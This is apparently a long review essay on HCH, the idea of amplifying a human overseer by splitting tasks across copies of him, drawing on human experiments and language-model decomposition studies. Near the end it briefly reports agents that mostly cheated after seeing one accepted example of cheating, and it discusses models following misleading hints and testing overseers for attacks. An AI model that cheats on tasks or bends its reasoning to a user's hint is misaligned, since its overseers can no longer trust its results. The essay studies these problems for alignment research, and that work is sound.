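The voting formula requires a figure for how often one copy is right, and experiments with people are one way to get it. Several research groups have shown each participant only a small part of a task that one person could do alone. Unlike copies of Hugh, the participants differ from one another, but their results show what an ordinary person can do with a restricted view.

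### Judging one step of an argument

In 2020 Ought tested whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones when each person sees a single step. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built a case for it even if it was false. Another expert who had read the review added quotations as evidence against each step.

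This is the case for one of the false claims, slightly simplified:

```
The reviewer is glad that the film's political message reached the
world despite a ban in China.
|-- The reviewer stresses what the film says about Chinese history.
|-- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
|-- The reviewer describes a politically charged reception.
`-- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.
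```

Each of the four subclaims had quotations for and against it. Ought calls this structure a claim tree of depth 2. A depth-1 tree has no subclaims, so its quotations support or undermine the main claim directly. A depth-0 tree is the main claim alone.

At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. Nobody saw the review or the other steps. Ought limited each judge to 400 to 600 characters of text, when a review might run to 5,000, but reports no time limit. At least four people judged each step, and the 49 claims Ought analysed received 2,722 judgements in all. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

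| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who called every claim false would be right 51% of the time, so the arguments helped only a little. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is too small to show that the extra level had any effect, and some depth-2 judges also had more text to read.

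These are also the most favorable figures, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data, separately for each depth. At depth 2, the rule took roughly the lowest probability any judge gave and failed the step if it was below 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which took the 25th percentile of the judges' answers and set the pass mark at 50%, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed, so 57% of the claims were judged correctly.

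A strict rule worked best because judges tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average answer was above 50%, even when the claim was false. A simple majority would probably have accepted many bad steps, and asking more judges would only have made this more certain.

Strict judging rejects more true claims in a bigger tree, though. Ten of 24 true claims survived an average of 4.2 steps, about what one would expect if each good step had an 81% chance of passing. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. With the same branching, such a tree has about 150 steps, and each good step would need a 99.93% chance of passing for nine in ten true claims to survive.

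### The false arguments that passed

Ought found that in eight of the nine false claims that got past the ordinary rule, the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One example is the claim about the Chinese film. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban, but admired it for its artistic treatment of history. None of the four subclaims links the excitement to the political message, so all four could be true and the claim would still be false.

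This is the same problem as the missing resale value. A judge who only checks whether each piece of evidence is sound will accept this argument. To reject it, the judge has to ask what is missing. The experiment's rules made this worse, because the expert arguing against the claim could only use quotations, and a quotation from a review can't show that the review leaves something out. Ought proposed letting that expert make claims as well. So part of the failure came from how Ought set up the task, and fixing that part might not have required better judges.

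Some false arguments relied on quotations that mislead out of context. One claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review. A judge who sees only 400 characters can't tell this, though it is obvious to a fluent reader with the whole page. A cleverer judge might at least suspect that "kids" was an insult.

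Mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 failures on true claims. In other failures, the evidence was hard to divide into small parts. For example, one paragraph describes a film's put-upon heroine dealing with a racist patient, a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

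The experts had the easier task, since they had read the entire review before splitting it up. In HCH the same person would write the subquestions and judge the answers, often without having read the source. Ought didn't measure its judges' ability, so it couldn't tell whether their answers varied widely because of differences in skill or because of unclear instructions, though it suspected the instructions.

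### Ten minutes each

In Relay, the 2018 experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns, the participants had to find the steps themselves, whereas Ought's judges only had to assess steps that somebody else had written. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the puzzle. Each later player took over a shared document of notes and a shared code editor, and the chain ended when somebody got the answer the website accepted.

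Over about three months, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle it started, which is within that range, but 12 hours for each puzzle it solved.

That comparison is rough because the solo times are estimates. Ought didn't have a second group solve the same puzzles alone. Also, 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer and might have succeeded with more turns. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals at this kind of puzzle.

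Three players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings between them, but 41 players in a row failed to solve another, Pandigital Step Numbers. They made good progress, but one line of the program was still wrong when the last player finished. The program had to keep track of which digits a number had already used, and the faulty line recorded the first digit as unused. The 41 turns add up to almost seven hours. One programmer with seven hours would probably have found the mistake, having understood the rest of the program by then, but each relay player had ten minutes to understand a long program and find the error.

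One volunteer later described spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. The volunteer made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle.

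So the relay's success depended partly on whether an earlier player had known how to separate out a task like the prime test. Hugh needs this skill at every node, and a few players who have it can make the next ten more useful. But a chain is a poor substitute for a tree, in which one copy could have asked a hundred others to check one line each. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that divided tasks into trees and showed each user a single node. Supporters of the approach don't expect a handful of people to solve hard problems this way without further techniques, such as storing and reusing good strategies.

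### Giving everyone the plot

The film-review judges made mistakes when a passage's meaning depended on the rest of the page. Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tried to solve this problem in *Context Trees*. They wanted Mechanical Turk workers to rate how important each scene is to a plot, without any worker having to take in the whole plot. They used a 4,193-word detective story, cut into 29 pieces, and a 104-minute film, cut into 30.

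In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man they left in a burning flat was already dead, because his skin felt warm to one and cold to the other. It felt different because the first officer had just been handling snow and the second had been feeling along a hot wall. In an early passage, the first officer puts out another man's burning clothes with snow. Anyone who reads only that passage will take it for ordinary action and miss that it is half of the solution.

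The method has two passes. On the way up, workers read four neighbouring pieces and write a summary. Other workers vote on the best summaries and combine three of them into a broader one, until a single summary covers the story. On the way down, new workers read the summaries from the top to the part in question, then rate the pieces below it from 1 to 7. Because people tend to think whatever they have just read is important, the system scales each rating by the importance of the part above. If a part has a weight of 0.5 and a worker rates its three pieces 3, 3 and 6, the pieces get weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

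Verroios and Bernstein compared this with workers who saw only four pieces and no summaries, and with workers who read the whole story or watched the whole film. They scored each method by how many of its top scenes were also among the top scenes ranked by four freelancers with reviewing experience, who had also read or watched the whole work.

When each method chose up to eight scenes from the film, the context tree agreed with the freelancers three to four times as often as the workers without summaries did. With six scenes, the tree's results were not statistically significantly different from those of people who had watched the whole film. On the story, the tree did about 50% better than the workers without summaries. It was significantly worse than people who had read the whole story at choosing six scenes, but within five percentage points of them at choosing eight or more. Both the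 tree and the freelancers had the snow scene in their top five.

The downward pass mattered more for the film than for the story. Workers given only the top-level summary did as well as the tree on the story but much worse on the film, since one paragraph can't hold the details of 104 minutes. Verroios and Bernstein also built a puzzle from a grid of 462,400 words, in which related words formed the shapes of letters and digits, and those formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, the player's racket and torso were mostly missing. In the downward pass, workers who had seen the rough picture restored much of both.

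This is good evidence that ordinary people with partial views can recover most of what the same sort of people do with a full view, but it isn't evidence that they can do more, which amplification needs. The tree also cost more than paying people to see the whole work, at $210 against $80 for the film and $70 against $40 for the story. That would matter less for a novel or a ten-season series, which few people would sit through, but Verroios and Bernstein had no full-view comparison at that scale.

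The workers also had only to read, summarise and rate, while two researchers had worked out that context should be passed back down. Hugh could use the same method in HCH by asking for a summary first and including it in every later question, but he would have to think of doing so. The method also loses the protection of a low-bandwidth overseer, because each worker reads several summaries at once.

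### Groups that talk

None of these experiments compared strong participants with weak ones. Psychologists have come closer with small groups, by measuring each member's intelligence and then the group's performance. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five.

In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues call c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and predicted the draughts results with a correlation of 0.52. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.19 with c, which was not statistically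 significant.

In the second study, with 152 groups, the final task was an architectural design exercise. Sixty-three people also did it alone, and their intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with their results. For groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and the group's result was 0.18, again not significant. Across both studies, c was more closely related to how well members could read feelings from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26). It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

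The weak correlation that Woolley and colleagues found doesn't show that Hugh's ability hardly matters once he works in a group. They assigned people to groups at random, so high and low scores partly cancelled out, and average intelligence varied much less between groups than intelligence does between people. If intelligence mattered exactly as much to a group's design as to one person's, and everything else varied as much as before, a correlation of 0.33 among individuals would shrink to about 0.20 among groups of three, which is close to the 0.18 they found. In a tree of copies, every member has Hugh's intelligence, so nothing cancels out.

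Estimates of the link's size differ across later studies. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.15 across both of Woolley and colleagues' studies. Part of the gap may come from the tasks. Bates and Gupta's groups did tasks such as completing patterns and filling in missing letters, which are close to IQ test questions, unlike brainstorming and negotiation.

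*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of this kind. Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced c in every attempt, while attempts by unconnected researchers had all failed at least in part. The correlation between c and members' average IQ was 0.32 in the independent studies and 0.10 in the others. Across 366 groups, average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance on a separate task, though about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Three earlier reviews of group performance more generally had put this correlation at 0.28.

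Woolley's side has a larger dataset. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found that the way a group worked together predicted its ability about twice as well as members' individual skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Riedl and Kim's own team and that only about half had been published. In Rowe and colleagues' own test of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. Individual and group scores both correlated with the students' marks on group assignments, at between 0.40 and 0.47.

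Members' ability seems to help small groups by an amount that depends a lot on the task. It's unclear how much of this applies to HCH, because these groups had two to six people who could all see the whole task and talk freely. If one member didn't understand a question, another could explain it. A strong member could also make up for weaker ones, which can't happen in HCH because the copies are all equally able.

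Some of what made groups succeed also has no obvious place in a tree. Copies who never talk don't need to take turns in conversation. Reading other people's feelings is probably less useful when everyone else is a copy of you, although a person who can tell what a reader will misunderstand should write better subquestions. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that good organisation matters as well as good members, but in a tree Hugh supplies the organisation too.

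### The trial nobody ran

None of these studies varied the participants' skill while keeping the decomposition fixed, so none tested how the base human's competence limits the result. Ought's claim trees would suit such a test. Researchers could give the same trees to strong and weak readers, adding more weak readers to each step until their accuracy stopped rising. If the weak readers caught up, skill would affect only how many people were needed. If their accuracy levelled off below that of the strong readers, adding people could not fully make up for lower skill, at least for film reviews.

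The trial would need more arguments than Ought had, because reliably telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes roughly 350 arguments per group if the groups judge different ones. It would also test only half of what Hugh does. A second trial would need to have strong and weak participants write the trees as well, with the same judges for both groups' trees, because most of the false arguments that got through in 2020 had a gap that somebody should have asked about.

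## Language models in the place of the human

Researchers can run such a trial far more easily with a language model in Hugh's place. They can send one model a thousand subquestions at once, and no call has access to any other, so the copies share only the model and its instructions. They can also keep the decomposition fixed while they replace a weak model with a strong one in every node or only in some. With people, they would have to recruit a new group for each replacement.

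Most of the work with language models has other aims, such as reading very long documents or cutting costs, so it bears on HCH only indirectly.

### Novels summarised by people who hadn't read them

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeats this until a single summary covers the book. Each call also includes earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

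People trained the model by writing summaries or picking the better of two, and they saw only what the model saw at that node. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran the final test on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data, and this time the raters had read them. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average they were much better. The full-book summaries scored well below any of the individual steps, because the mistakes at each level added up.

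The way people judged the steps made this worse. They compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so they gave full marks to a faithful summary of a wrong summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". Nobody judging the higher-level summaries had the passage to check it against. Wu and colleagues thought it would have helped to let people go back to the source, but GPT-3 could read only about 1,400 words at a time.

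Information can be lost even if every summary is accurate. A novel may build up resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Clues in a mystery are just as easy to lose, like the snow in the detective story.

The experiment also gives an early comparison between a weak base and a strong one on the same tree. On a test that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 41.5 and a 6-billion-parameter one 36.8. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

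### Splits written by people

Cutting up the books took no skill, but Ought, which had moved from human volunteers to language models, worked on tasks that were hard to divide. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer starts with a simple way of dividing a task and tests it on examples with known answers. The developer then uses the record of calls to find the step that went wrong, improves it, and tries again. For instance, a program that identifies the placebo used in a medical trial might do better if it first lists the experiments in the paper and then identifies the placebo in each one.

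Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing placebos, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The developer who produced these large gains always had the correct answers, which nobody in an HCH tree has. The developer is more like Alice's team, who write the manual before the tree runs.

Reppert and colleagues also cite a finding that models got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. Combining answers is therefore a separate skill from answering subquestions, at least for the models of 2022.

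In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested what a model gains and loses when it answers subquestions in isolation. They gave an early model from the AI company Anthropic 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways. In separate tests, they added misleading hints, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer, and inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. An answer that stays the same however the reasoning is changed probably didn't come from that reasoning.

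| How the model reasons | Correct answers | Accuracy lost to a misleading hint | Answers that change after an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, in one call | 86.0% | 11.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions, all answered in one call | 85.6% | 16.0 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions, each answered in a separate call | 81.8% | 3.6 points | 33.6% |

Separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points but removed most of the hint's effect, since a copy that never sees a hint can't follow it. This is a small, measured example of the trade Christiano proposed for low-bandwidth overseers. This protection works only if the subquestions leave out the hint, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to use 14 worked examples to teach the model to write subquestions that made sense on their own. They corrected the examples by hand whenever they noticed a new kind of failure.

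### A root that doesn't read the text

By 2025, models could do much more of the splitting themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that resembles Ought's pointers. The call at the top of the tree, the root, receives the question, the text's length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest. The text is stored as a variable in a Python session. The root writes code that searches the text, sends pieces of it to other calls and saves their replies in new variables. After each step, the root sees only the beginning of what the code printed.

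The root can use code, which Ought's volunteers didn't have. With one short loop, it can ask the same question about each of ten thousand lines of text and then count the answers without error.

The allowed depth limits how deeply calls can be nested. At depth 0 the root can run code but can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at depths 2 and 3 the calls can open sessions and make calls of their own. Zhang and colleagues compared these setups with a single direct call on four kinds of task. One root was GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its subquestions. The other was Qwen3-Coder, a weaker open model that answered its own subquestions. The scores are out of 100.

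| Root | Set-up | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One direct call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| | Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| | Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| | Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| | Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | One direct call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
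| | Depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| | Depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| | Depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| | Depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The zeros for document research only mean that millions of words don't fit into one call. In the last two columns the text did fit, so those gains come from handling it better. Most of the gain on the first two tasks was already there at depth 0, when the root had no copies to consult, so being able to search the text seems to have mattered more there than having copies. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) similarly finds that, on long texts, calls to other copies add only marginal gains when a model revises its own search programs using signs of its own uncertainty.

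Copies mattered most in the last column, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 improved there with every level of depth, though the test had only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder gained from depth on document research but mostly did worse with it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to programming errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that wouldn't run, and at greater depth its calls made the same errors and returned the failures to the calls above them. So an extra level helped when the root could split a task reliably but tended to hurt otherwise.

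The weakness could be partly fixed. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and trained it only to act as the root, using about a thousand examples that Qwen3-Coder had produced on unrelated tasks. They reasoned that answering a subquestion is much like answering any other request, but that the model had never learned to run the tree. Its scores rose by a median of 28%. Including examples of good splits in a root's instructions also helped, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

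Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated parts of the work with two other open models and found that depth 2 never beat depth 1. On a task that required only finding one phrase in a long text, both models scored 100% with a direct call, but DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. On a labelling and counting task, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% with a direct call, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

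Wang ran each test once, on 20 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. One of the gains is also doubtful. DeepSeek went from 0% to 42.1% on the counting task at depth 1, but Wang notes that in the 0% run the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format.

### A better splitter or a better answerer

In these trees, the root splits the task and the calls below it answer the pieces. Several groups have varied the root and the lower calls separately, and disagree about which matters more.

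In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model write a plan of subtasks for competition mathematics problems and another carry them out. They tested all nine pairings of three sizes of the same model, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Enlarging either model improved accuracy, but enlarging the one that did the subtasks helped much more, almost as much as enlarging both. They recommend a strong model for the subtasks and, for the plan, a model that can follow basic instructions.

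*PEAR* (2025) found the opposite on tasks that involve using tools. With the weak Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system solved about 30% of tasks, even when a stronger model carried out the plan. With the strong Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash carrying out the plan, it solved about 50%.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, explain much of this disagreement by testing five kinds of work with the same set-up. On questions about company filings, a weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 27 billion gave these results:

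| | Weak model carries out the plan | Strong model carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

To measure what a better planner is worth, they average its effect over the two columns, one for each model that might carry out the plan:

½(20.0 − 28.7) + ½(57.3 − 60.0) = −5.7 points.

The same calculation for the other role gives

½(60.0 − 28.7) + ½(57.3 − 20.0) = 34.3 points.

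The two effects always add up to the gain from replacing the weak model with the strong one in both roles, which is 28.6 points here. The total matters most for HCH because Hugh fills every role, so a better Hugh improves all of them.

| Kind of work | Better planner | Better model for the subtasks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up clinical records | +29.0 | +3.0 | +32.0 |
| Repairing software | +20.0 | −0.5 | +19.5 |
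| Questions about company filings | −5.7 | +34.3 | +28.6 |

The subtask role also gained more on olympiad mathematics and on tasks with a wide choice of tools, by 28.1 and 12.6 points. Jiang and colleagues relate the pattern to the kind of work involved. Answering a clinical question is mostly a matter of choosing the right database query, which the plan settles, while finding a figure in a company filing requires searching a long document, however good the plan is. On software repair, the result depended on which models were compared. With two stronger models, using the better one as planner added 25.3 points and using it for the subtasks added 22.6.

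The studies probably understate how much the splitter matters in HCH. A model that receives a complete plan and can take many steps may be able to fix a bad plan, but a copy of Hugh who receives only "What did the repair in #2 cost?" can't fix the plan because he doesn't see it.

### What the lower copies fail to pass on

There is also reason to expect the copies at the bottom to matter a great deal when the source is long. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems in which a small model reads a document and writes a summary, and a larger model answers a question from the summary alone, so it can't use anything the summary left out.

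They measured how much a summary conveys by how much more probable it is given its own document than given an average document from the collection. In the car example, "The car has needed some repairs" would fit nearly every service record, so it conveys almost nothing about this one. If "new gearbox seal in June, two oil top-ups since" is 32 times as probable given this record as given an average one, it conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

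On questions about patients' records, enlarging the reading model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%. The larger model's summaries were also less than a quarter as long and conveyed over five times as much information per word. Enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by only 12%. This comparison favors the reading model, because the answering model was already large and had less room to improve. Still, with reading models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two-stage system scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o, a much larger model, did on its own.

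In roughly equal shares of the readers' failures, the summary contained a wrong answer, contained no answer, or left out a detail the answer needed. The last kind is the same failure as the lost warranty, and a better root wouldn't have recovered the missing detail.

### Whether many weak calls add up to a strong one

Meyerson and colleagues had already shown, using a million-move puzzle, that a cheap model can do very long tasks if someone supplies the strategy. *SCOPE* (2026) is more relevant to the question of a threshold because its method also looks for the strategy. It turns a written policy into a program of small questions, which a model answers one at a time. Once the questions are small enough for a weak model, accuracy depends much less on which model answers them. Programs for weaker models end up with more questions.

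Less able models need more nodes but end up with answers nearly as good, as we would expect if there is a threshold. However, the search for questions needs a score to choose between candidate programs, so it works only where somebody can already tell good answers from bad. In *SCOPE*, splitting the task also helped little when a strong model could handle all of it.

On long texts, a tree of calls to a weak model often beats one call to a strong model. Qwen3-Coder at depth 1 scored 48.0 on labelling and counting, against 44.0 for a direct call to GPT-5, and the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained as a root came close to a direct call to GPT-5 on three tasks. But a tree of calls to GPT-5 can score much higher than a tree of calls to a weaker model. On comparing pairs, the best score for any tree was 23.1 with Qwen3-Coder and 76.0 with GPT-5, and more depth didn't close this gap.

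The first comparison is the encouraging one for amplification, which only needs Hugh with helpers to beat Hugh alone. The second matters for competition with AI systems that have helpers of their own. It is also closest to the question of Hugh and the mechanic, and the evidence there favours the mechanic at the depths and budgets tried so far.

Using one model everywhere has a further cost. Across all five kinds of work, Jiang and colleagues found that the teams with the best accuracy for their price were mixtures of different models. Checking shows why. They added a third model that reviewed the plan before anyone carried it out, and kept the model that did the work the same:

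| Planner | No reviewer | GLM-5.1 reviews | GPT-5.4 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4's plans did not improve when it reviewed them itself, and they scored five points lower when GLM-5.1, the weaker planner, reviewed them. GLM-5.1's plans improved a little with its own review and a lot with GPT-5.4's. In HCH, only Hugh reviews Hugh's plans. The result supports the proposal to put several different people at the base, provided that at least one of them is better at the part the others get wrong.

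### Parts that depend on each other

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Long chains of reasoning cause similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues tested their system, with GPT-5.2 as the root, on linked problems in which later parts need the answers to earlier ones. They ran it once without hints and once with hints about how to divide the problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved.

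| Subject | One direct call | Tree of depth 1 | Tree of depth 1, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the tree was far better than a direct call at logic and chess and far worse at mathematics and computer science. With hints, the same model in the same tree beat the direct call in every subject. So the mathematics problems could be divided, but GPT-5.2 didn't find the right division by itself, and using the wrong one was worse than not dividing at all.

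Defenders and critics of HCH can both cite that result. Defenders can say that dependence between parts is an obstacle only until someone learns how to handle it. Critics can reply that the person who learned how was outside the tree and understood the problems.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. On school mathematics, one continuous chain of reasoning got 93.5% right, and a plan with parallel parts got 90.8%. On competition mathematics the figures were 50.1% and 48.0%. But on writing a story that contains the answers to ten trivia questions, the parallel plan scored 63.9% against the single chain's 51.3%. The questions are independent, so nothing is lost when a separate call answers each one. Plans with parallel parts used roughly four times as much text as a single chain.

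### From models back to Hugh

Errors probably spread through copies of a person as they do through copies of a model. In both cases, the copies repeat the same habits and can't recover what a lower copy left out. The finding that depth helps good roots and hurts bad ones also seems likely to hold for people, since each level adds another chance to split a question badly.

The reasons for failure may not carry over so well to humans. Many of weak models' failures are clerical. Qwen3-Coder wrote code that wouldn't run, and Liu and colleagues' smaller models often produced plans in a format that the program couldn't read. Hugh would seldom make either mistake. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also differs from a 14-billion one in nearly everything, including vocabulary, factual knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. That isn't much like the difference between an average person and a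 clever one, so the sizes of these effects are of little use for estimating how many copies of Hugh would replace a mechanic.

People may also benefit more from splitting a task than models do. Kimi K2 did best when it read everything at once, and it can hold tens of thousands of words in its context, which no person can do. Hugh has 15 minutes and forgets the first page by the time he reaches the tenth, so without splitting he often couldn't answer at all.

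A language model's knowledge also complicates the comparison with people. A node that handles one clause of a contract already knows much of contract law from training. Yudkowsky's one-day copies had to start from arithmetic, but every copy of GPT-5 starts with calculus, so the success of a tree of language models doesn't show whether a tree of people could have acquired the same knowledge from books. This knowledge can also cause wrong answers. Wang asked DeepSeek for the made-up "magic numbers" in a text, and at depth 2 it once replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A copy somewhere in the tree had answered from memory instead of from the text.

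Developers can also train a model to run a tree. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, and about a thousand examples were enough for a clear gain. People can learn to split questions too, but after months Ought's volunteers still didn't agree on how to do it. If the base were a trained model, "Hugh's ability" would no longer be fixed, and the question about thresholds would largely become one of what to train.

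The largest gap in these studies is that they score only answers, while HCH is supposed to keep Hugh's good intentions as well as add to his ability. A language model doesn't have settled intentions like Hugh's for a tree to preserve or lose. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, but nearly all of them cheated after reading one example of cheating that had been accepted. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' misleading hints come nearest to testing intentions, but resisting a wrong suggestion about a science question is very different from staying honest with a user through six levels of delegation.

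## Smarter or AI-assisted people at the base

Developers can improve a base language model with more training. If the base is a person, they can choose someone better and train them, give each copy more time, give the person AI tools, or enhance the person's intelligence biologically. The first three are available today, but nobody yet has a biological method that makes a person much more intelligent.

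Any of the four options could make Hugh more capable, but amplification also requires that developers can test for attacks in what he might read and have good reason to think he means well. His copies have to behave alike, and a model has to be able to imitate him. Each option affects these conditions differently.

| Option | Testing for attacks | Intentions | Copies behave alike | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
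| Choose and train someone better | Works as before, if the testers understand the answers | As well known as anyone's | Yes | Needs a more capable model |
| More time per copy | Much harder, because each copy reads more | May drift over long periods | Less, as copies learn different things | Needs a model that learns as the person does |
| Biological enhancement | Testers may be unable to judge the answers | No track record | Yes | Needs the most capable model |
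| AI tools | Has to cover the tool too | Known for the person but not for the tool | Yes, including the tool's mistakes | Easier, if the model can use the same tool |

### Choosing and training people

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the job of overseeing an AI system usually goes to subject experts, who can judge whether its output is accurate, or to people trained to detect AI failures. The mechanic would be a subject expert, while Bob with his manual is closer to a trained overseer. Both also need what the paper calls "fitting intentions", which include the willingness to do the job attentively. A well-meaning mechanic who stops concentrating at the fortieth service record doesn't meet that condition.

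Developers can at least look at a person's past conduct. Yudkowsky doubted amplification, but he called Christiano and Carl Shulman reasonably aligned and was willing to give them enormous power if he expected them to give it back. Still, he thought that vetting even 100 people for the trustworthiness such a project needs would be a huge task. Christiano said that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker, because he had a different idea of what they would have to do. But each extra requirement shrinks the pool. If one adult in a thousand is able enough, and one in a hundred of those passes vetting, a country with 50 million adults has 500 candidates.

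Christiano's test of 10⁸ simple queries would work for an expert much as it does for Hugh, but it might need better testers. Someone who knows nothing about gearboxes can't tell whether a mechanic's odd reply shows expertise or corruption. The mechanic also understands technical arguments that would mean nothing to Hugh, which gives an attacker more arguments to try.

### Giving each copy more time

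Giving one person more time is easy, but giving more time to every example in a training run is hard. A million examples at one day each take 4,000 person-years, assuming 250 working days a year. At a month each, they take about 84,000. Yudkowsky's one-day copies came from this constraint.

Hugh also reads more in a longer workday. In eight hours he can read 120,000 words, so it is impossible to test everything he might see. His copies also have more time to diverge. After 15 minutes they are still much the same person, but after a year one may have learned calculus and another contract law, and answering strangers' questions for that long could change the copies' attitudes.

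Imitation becomes harder too, because a model would have to copy how Hugh learns as well as what he can do. Critics of imitation learning doubt that it can, and one offered AlphaZero as a test case. Suppose a model trains on records of AlphaZero improving at chess from nothing to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then continues without any games or weight updates. The critic was sure it would never reach 3500, as the real AlphaZero did by playing millions more games. Defenders of imitation learning replied that a good enough imitation of a learner would learn too, provided it could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

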